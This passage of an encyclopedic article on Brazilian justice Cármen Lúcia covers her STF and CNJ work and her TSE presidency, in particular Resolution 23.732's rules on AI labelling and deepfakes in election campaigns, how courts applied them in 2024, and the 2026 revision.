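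The PT and another party sued in June 2018 to make her schedule the cases. Mendes disagreed with her about early imprisonment but rejected the suit because he considered the order of cases a matter for the court's president. She left the presidency that September without scheduling them. Her successor, Toffoli, also waited until after the election. In December Marco Aurélio ordered the release of people serving sentences before their final appeal, except those whom judges had separate grounds to detain. Toffoli blocked the order the same day. The full court ended early imprisonment on 7 November 2019 by 6 votes to 5, with Cármen Lúcia in the minority. Lula left prison the next day.

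An earlier ruling would probably not have let Lula run for president in 2018, because Brazilian law bars candidates once an appeal court has upheld certain convictions, whether or not they are in prison. But he could have campaigned for the PT's replacement candidate, Fernando Haddad, who lost to Bolsonaro.

Several scholars attribute the problem to the court's rules as much as to Cármen Lúcia's choices. Barbosa, in *Quando um não quer, onze não julgam*, argues that the way the court controls its agenda is dysfunctional by design, even if it sometimes produces a well-timed decision. Trigueiro wants the justices to set the docket together. This would have prevented the 2018 dispute, though a majority could also use a shared docket to avoid inconvenient cases. He notes that the growth of online voting has since weakened the president's control, because cases can now reach all eleven justices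 without being placed on the in-person docket.

In October 2021 Cármen Lúcia ordered the Superior Court of Justice to schedule a habeas corpus case that it had kept waiting for more than a year. She ruled that the delay violated the constitutional right to a trial within a reasonable time.

### Prisons and domestic violence at the CNJ

As chair of the CNJ, Cármen Lúcia could collect information from courts across the country and set administrative rules for them, but she could not build prisons or hire guards. She began making unannounced visits to prisons in late 2016. In January 2017 gangs killed more than a hundred prisoners in a series of massacres that began in Manaus, and she pressed state courts to review the cases of people held without a conviction.

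Brazil had no reliable national list of its prisoners. The CNJ expanded an existing database of arrest warrants into one that tracked each person in custody. In August 2018 it listed about 602,000 prisoners, roughly 40 per cent of whom had not been convicted, although some states had not finished entering their data.

The database stayed in use after her presidency, but its figures were not always clear. When Toffoli blocked Marco Aurélio's order in December 2018, he relied on an estimate from the database that 169,000 prisoners could benefit. Trigueiro recounts that in October 2019 the CNJ counted only 4,895 warrants issued solely because an appeal court had upheld a conviction. The 2018 estimate included many people whom judges could have kept in prison for other reasons.

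A separate register tracked pregnant and nursing prisoners. Its first count, for the end of 2017, recorded 373 pregnant and 249 nursing women, 622 in all. The register showed judges where these women were but did not entitle them to release. In February 2018 the STF's Second Panel, on which Cármen Lúcia did not then sit, ruled that most pregnant women and mothers of young children awaiting trial should be held under house arrest rather than in jail.

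In 2015, before her presidency, Cármen Lúcia started a programme in which courts devote three weeks a year to domestic violence cases, and at the CNJ she made it part of a national policy. State courts received about 388,000 new domestic violence cases in 2017, 16 per cent more than in 2016. That rise could reflect more violence or more women reporting it, so it is weak evidence of whether the policy worked. A resolution of September 2018 made the policy permanent, and courts still hold the special weeks.

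### Acting President of the Republic

Temer had no vice-president, so when he travelled abroad the speaker of the lower house, Rodrigo Maia, was first in line to stand in for him, followed by the Senate's president, Eunício Oliveira. Both wanted to run in the October 2018 election, and anyone who served as president in the six months before it could not run for another office. From April they therefore left the country whenever Temer did, and Cármen Lúcia stood in as president instead.

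Sources disagree on whether she stood in for Temer four or five times, but four is better supported. Aquino (2018), reporting for the state news agency, counted the period that began on 23 July, when Temer left for Mexico and South Africa, as her fourth. Congresso em Foco (2018) gave the same number and calculated that she would have served 11 days in total by the end of that week. Temer then cancelled planned trips to Colombia and Paraguay, according to Crusoé's *Temer quer mandar Cármen Lúcia para a Colômbia*. By the time he went to the United Nations in late September, Toffoli had taken over the STF and stood in for him instead.

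Her duties were mostly routine. On 23 July she was due to meet the governors of Rio Grande do Sul, Piauí and Minas Gerais, while Toffoli, still the STF's vice-president, handled the court's urgent requests.

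## Running elections and writing rules for AI at the Superior Electoral Court

Cármen Lúcia first became president of the TSE in April 2012, more than four years before she headed the STF. She was the first woman in the post and held it until November 2013. Her main task was to run the municipal elections of October 2012, the first to which the Clean Record law (*Lei da Ficha Limpa*) validly applied.

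That 2010 statute kept Lula from running in 2018 after his conviction. Its bans last at least eight years and begin even if the candidate can still appeal. The TSE applied it in 2010, but the STF later ruled that it had come too late for that year, because the constitution requires a year's notice of changes to the electoral process. In February 2012 the STF upheld the law by 7 votes to 4, with Cármen Lúcia in the majority. Opponents argued that it punished people who were still legally innocent. She rejected much the same argument in the cases about imprisoning people before their final appeal.

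Candidates whom lower courts had disqualified could stay on the ballot while they appealed, but their votes counted only if the appeal succeeded. The TSE received thousands of appeals over candidacies in 2012, and some towns voted without knowing whether the leading candidate could take office.

She returned as a full member in 2022, in time for that October's vote on the Brasil Paralelo documentary. In June 2023 the court tried Bolsonaro for abuse of political power and misuse of the media. As president, he had told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that Brazil's voting machines were open to fraud. With the count at 3–1 against him, Cármen Lúcia cast the vote that formed the majority. She described the meeting as a monologue that attacked the courts with claims they had already refuted. The court ruled against him 5–2 and barred him from running until 2030. The two dissenters, including Kassio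 Nunes Marques, who later succeeded her as the TSE's president, thought the meeting was not serious enough to justify the penalty.

### How the court makes its rules

The TSE issues its detailed election rules as resolutions. Article 105 of the 1997 Elections Law gives it until 5 March of an election year to issue them, after a public hearing. The same article forbids the court to restrict rights or create penalties that the statute does not contain. Article 57-J gives it broader power to regulate online campaigning according to the technology in use at each election.

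A rapporteur prepares draft rules with the court's staff, takes suggestions from the regional electoral courts and the public, holds a hearing and proposes a final text to the seven judges. Cármen Lúcia, then the TSE's vice-president, was the rapporteur for the 2024 rules on campaigning. The TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024) sets out the draft, the public's suggestions and her answers side by side. One contributor proposed barring digital influencers from political expression before the campaign and fining them for each appearance. She accepted the proposal in part. The final text protects personal political opinions on social media and at concerts, but not the hiring of people to promote someone else.

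### Resolution 23.732

The court approved her text on 27 February 2024. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) amends a 2019 resolution on campaigning, adding its AI rules as articles such as 9-B and 9-C. Article 37 defines synthetic content as any image, video, audio, text or virtual object that digital technology has generated or significantly modified.

Under Article 9-B, a campaign that uses AI to create or alter images or sounds must disclose this prominently and name the technology. Audio must begin with the notice. Still images need a visible label and a mention in the audio description, videos need both the audio and still-image notices, and printed material needs a notice on every page. Campaigns don't have to label improvements to picture or sound quality, logos, or the common montage that puts a candidate and a supporter in the same photograph. They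 may use chatbots and avatars if they disclose them, but may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

Article 9-C bans fabricated or manipulated content that spreads "notoriously untrue" or decontextualised facts and could damage the fairness or integrity of the election. It also bans the use of deepfakes to help or harm a candidacy. This covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person, even with the person's permission. The penalty is loss of the candidacy, or of the office if the candidate has already won it, and possible criminal liability. Under Article 9-H, a judge may also impose an existing Elections Law fine of 5,000 to 30,000 reais.

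Article 9-D requires platforms to offer reporting channels, assess their effect on elections in each election year, and act against serious falsehoods about the electoral process without waiting for a judge. Article 9-E makes them jointly liable if they fail to immediately remove certain content during the election period, including attacks on democracy, falsehoods about voting or counting, threats against election officials, hate speech, and AI content that breaks the labelling rules.

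Suppose a candidate for mayor loses her voice a week before the vote and has an AI clone of it read her radio advertisement. Article 9-C bans the advertisement, even with her consent and a label at the start, because it uses synthetic audio to recreate a living person's voice in favour of a candidacy. If she used a generic AI voice instead, the label would probably be enough, although the word "fictitious" in the article leaves some doubt.

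If a rival clones her voice to fake a confession to buying votes, he breaks both bans. A judge can order the clip's removal and fine him, and he risks losing his candidacy. The clause on AI content in Article 9-E made platforms liable only for content that broke the labelling rules. If the rival had labelled the clip as AI-made, it would still have been illegal, but the platform would not have been liable under that clause. The court closed this gap in 2026.

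### The 2024 elections

The TSE elected Cármen Lúcia president by 6 votes to 1 on 7 May 2024. O Mundo Diplomático (2024) described the secret ballot as purely symbolic, since seniority decides the post. She took office on 3 June. That October, more than 155 million people were registered to vote for mayors and councillors in over 5,500 municipalities.

She inherited an anti-disinformation centre, set up that March, which linked the TSE with the 27 regional electoral courts, the police, prosecutors and the main platforms. According to the TSE's *Relatório de Ações e Resultados Eleições 2024* (2024), members of the public sent its alert system 5,250 reports between 4 June and 27 October. Staff shelved 1,972 as incomplete or off topic, and sent 2,127 to platforms, mostly WhatsApp, and 1,287 to regional courts. Partner agencies followed up about 70. The 5,250 reports covered every kind of election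 falsehood, so they don't measure AI use.

The TSE's *Relatório da gestão 2026* (2026), the official account of Cármen Lúcia's presidency, reports that the court had registered 9,493 new cases from the 2024 elections and judged 7,688 by 9 April 2026. But most disputes begin in local courts, and many never reach the TSE.

Two outside projects looked specifically for AI. One was by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. It searched news sites, social networks and 290 public WhatsApp groups for posts that mentioned deepfakes or AI. DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) lists 78 confirmed or alleged cases between 1 May and 27 October, in 67 cities, a little over 1 per cent of the municipalities that voted. The cases included 48 videos, 17 audio clips and six images, and DFRLab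 could not establish the format of the other seven. In 27 cases the content accused a candidate of a crime or other misconduct. Ten imitated journalists or news programmes, and five were fake pornography of women running for office. People had reported 49 of the 78 cases to the authorities.

The second project, the AI Observatory in Elections, concluded in *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024) that AI was not used on the mass scale many had expected. Candidates mostly used it for campaign songs, which helped those with little money. The false story with the greatest impact in the first round relied on image manipulation that involved little AI.

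Both counts could be too low. DFRLab could find a deepfake only if somebody had called it one, so it would have missed any that fooled everybody, and outsiders could not see private WhatsApp chats. But DFRLab's count may also include false allegations. DFRLab and NetLab UFRJ's *The proliferation of deepfakes will be difficult to measure* (2024), which describes the researchers' tests of different search methods, had warned of these problems before the vote.

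The most difficult case arose in Fortaleza during the runoff, when a recording circulated of a voice like candidate André Fernandes's talking about giving a lot of money to pastors and community leaders. Fernandes called it a deepfake. One expert found signs of AI or imitation, another concluded that the voice was his, and detection tools gave conflicting results. A ban on deepfakes is of little use if nobody can tell within a few days whether a recording is one. The ban also makes it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine leaks as deepfakes.

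### How judges applied the rules

The AI Observatory found 60 decisions from 16 August to 7 October that mentioned artificial intelligence. Judges often asked whether a voter could be fooled. A judge in Tauá, in Ceará state, allowed a video with a flying saucer because it was obviously a joke. A judge in São Paulo refused to remove an image of a candidate in a jail cell because it was crude and plainly unreal. But a judge in Teresina suspended a campaign broadcast because it did not disclose that AI had made the music.

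This test is sensible, but Article 9-C does not include it. The article bans deepfakes even when they deceive nobody. Bruno Reis, the mayor of Salvador, posted videos in which AI put his face on a dancing man's body. They harmed nobody and deceived hardly anyone, but they altered a living person's image to favour a candidacy. He labelled them on Instagram but not on TikTok, though a label would not have made them legal under the article.

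The TSE later took the stricter view in a case about another AI-altered TikTok video, by a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza. It treated the ban as objective and held that a fine applied, according to the summary in Election Judgments, a database of court rulings. This reading makes the rule easier to predict, but it also forbids harmless jokes.

Some judges also had trouble recognising a deepfake. In Gravataí, in the far south, a council candidate criticised the local health service by posting a picture of two opponents as clowns. One judge accepted the claim that it was a deepfake and ordered its removal. A second judge called it a crude montage in very poor taste. The second reading was better, because the deepfake ban covers audio and video but not still images.

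### Did the rules work?

The AI rules gave victims a quick remedy and gave judges something to apply. It is much less clear whether they reduced the number of deepfakes, because deepfake tools had not been widely available in any earlier Brazilian election that could be compared with 2024. The threat of losing office may have deterred campaigns. But the tools were also new and less convincing than they soon became, and older kinds of falsehood were easy to produce and worked well.

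Later figures favour the second explanation. A study by the fact-checking agency Lupa found that fake content made with AI rose by 308 per cent, or about fourfold, from 2024 to 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). Article 3-C had extended the labels and bans to political content outside campaigns, so they were in force throughout 2025. The figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine and covers more than elections.

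Article 27-A required platforms that sold political advertising to keep a searchable archive of it, updated in real time. Its definition of political content was broad enough to include government proposals, bills and anyone in elected office. In response, Google stopped accepting political advertisements in Brazil in May 2024. This removed a legal way for candidates to reach voters without giving the public an archive of Google's political ads.

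### Objections to the rules

Many lawyers object that the TSE wrote rules that should have come from Congress. Article 105 of the Elections Law lets the TSE explain the law but not add penalties, yet Article 9-C of the court's rules treats any deepfake as an abuse that requires the candidate's removal. Courts normally remove someone for abuse only after weighing how serious it was. The court's defenders can reply that Congress told the TSE to keep up with technology in Article 57-J of the Elections Law, and that statutes already punished misuse of the media with loss of office. These are good arguments for requiring labels on AI content but weaker ones for the automatic penalty. A judge could avoid the problem by reading Article 9-C as still requiring proof that the abuse was serious.

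The TSE's rules conflicted with statute most sharply over platforms. Article 9-E made platforms liable without a court order, while the 2014 law on platforms still generally required one. In June 2025 the STF ruled on that law and left the TSE's own rules in force, which settled the question in Cármen Lúcia's favour more than a year after her resolution. Because the two courts share three justices, critics must take their complaint to a court that includes some of the people who wrote the rules.

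Others accept the court's authority but find the text unclear. Abradep, an academy of electoral lawyers, argues that people confuse generative AI with deepfakes because the results overlap, and it wants a fuller list of forbidden conduct. The 2024 text supports this criticism. Article 9-B allows labelled avatars, while Article 9-C bans synthetic video of fictitious people. The phrase "gravely decontextualised" is even vaguer, since campaigns routinely quote opponents selectively.

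Cármen Lúcia's resolution contains a partial remedy. Under Articles 9-F and 9-G, the TSE publishes its rulings on falsehoods about the electoral process, and lower judges must follow them when the same material reappears. This helps more with a rumour about voting machines that has spread to many towns than with insults between candidates, which produced most of the doubtful cases. *Construindo Consensos*, a study by the Brasília law school IDP of regional courts' deepfake decisions, tries to limit what these courts judge through the idea of "electoral indifference", meaning that some content has too little to do with an election for them to rule on it.

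The third worry is that platforms will remove too much. Article 9-E required immediate removal, did not require platforms to hear the author, and set no penalty for deleting a lawful post. Supporters reply that the liability covers only listed risks during the election period, when a correction may arrive after people have voted. That justifies quickly removing a false polling date, but it is a less persuasive reason for quickly removing hate speech, which is often harder to judge and no easier to correct after an election than before one.

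### Her views on AI

In her inaugural speech on 3 June 2024, Cármen Lúcia said that the "algorithm of hate" is visible and sits at everyone's table. She said that lies provoke hatred and violence, which then reproduce, but that such hatreds can be overcome. Brasil de Fato reported that she called the spread of lies on social media a tyrannical insult to democracies. Correio da Manhã (2024) quoted her as saying there was a remedy for the "virus of lies". Lula, the heads of both houses of Congress and her predecessor, Moraes, were in the audience.

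"Algorithm" here mainly means the systems that choose what people see on social media, and she warned that people could lose the ability to judge for themselves. Her 2024 resolution and her complaint a year later about "little sovereign tyrants" online rest on the same idea. The reported parts of the speech do not mention AI in work, science or war, or whether people could lose control of advanced systems. Her rules are similarly narrow and treat AI as a new way to deceive voters, a problem electoral courts have long dealt with.

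### The 2026 rules and the early handover

In an order of 15 December 2025, she assigned the drafting of the rules for the 2026 general elections to her vice-president, Nunes Marques. He received 326 suggestions on the campaign rules, and the court held its first hearing for Indigenous peoples, in Belém. The judges approved his text unanimously on 2 March 2026, with Cármen Lúcia presiding. In his vote, published with the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), he called her 2024 text solid and said he did not want to threaten candidates or dampen the competition for votes.

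His revision kept her labeling rules and bans and added new restrictions. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. Platforms are now jointly liable if they fail to remove banned AI content, labeled or not, or leave up copies of posts they know a court has ordered removed.

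The new rules also cover general-purpose AI systems, which the 2024 rules largely did not. Companies that offer these systems may no longer let them rank candidates, recommend one or express a preference, even at a user's request, or make sexual images of candidates. These bans do not clearly cover factual errors, such as when Google's Gemini gave users false information in 2024 that a candidate in Belo Horizonte had already won, though he still faced a runoff.

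Article 9-I responds to cases like the Fortaleza recording. When manipulation is too hard to prove, a judge may require whoever published the material to show that it is lawful and true. If the judge does so and the experts disagree, the publisher loses. A politician could use this to suppress a genuine leak that the publisher cannot authenticate. The revision gives users more protection against over-removal. In several categories where platforms must act without a court order, they now have to tell users why they removed a post and allow an appeal. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a note from three Brazilian digital-rights and research groups, finds both important advances and problems in the new text.

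Cármen Lúcia chose to leave before applying it, although her two-year term ran until 3 June 2026, The Rio Times (2026) reported. On 14 April, the court elected Nunes Marques to succeed her, with André Mendonça as his vice-president. The TSE's *Portaria nº 164, de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), the order in which she named a nine-member transition team, gives no reason for the date. Her early departure gave her successor nearly five months instead of four before the October vote.

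Nunes Marques took office on 12 May. Bolsonaro had nominated both him and Mendonça to the STF. Nunes Marques invited every former president to the ceremony, including Bolsonaro and Fernando Collor, both of whom the STF had convicted. The invitations followed protocol but increased tension within the STF, according to Azedo (2026), in *Nunes Marques convida Bolsonaro e Collor para posse*.

He had promised to be firmer about unlawful AI in campaigns, and the court did enforce the labelling rule against Lindbergh Farias, a PT congressman. Farias had posted an apparently AI-made video without a clear label before the campaign officially began, and Bolsonaro's party complained. Mendonça ordered the video's removal, and the full court upheld his order in the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). That provisional decision concerned one video with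 a known author, so it is weak evidence of how the rules performed in October against anonymous clips on WhatsApp, where DFRLab had found the largest share of its cases in 2024.
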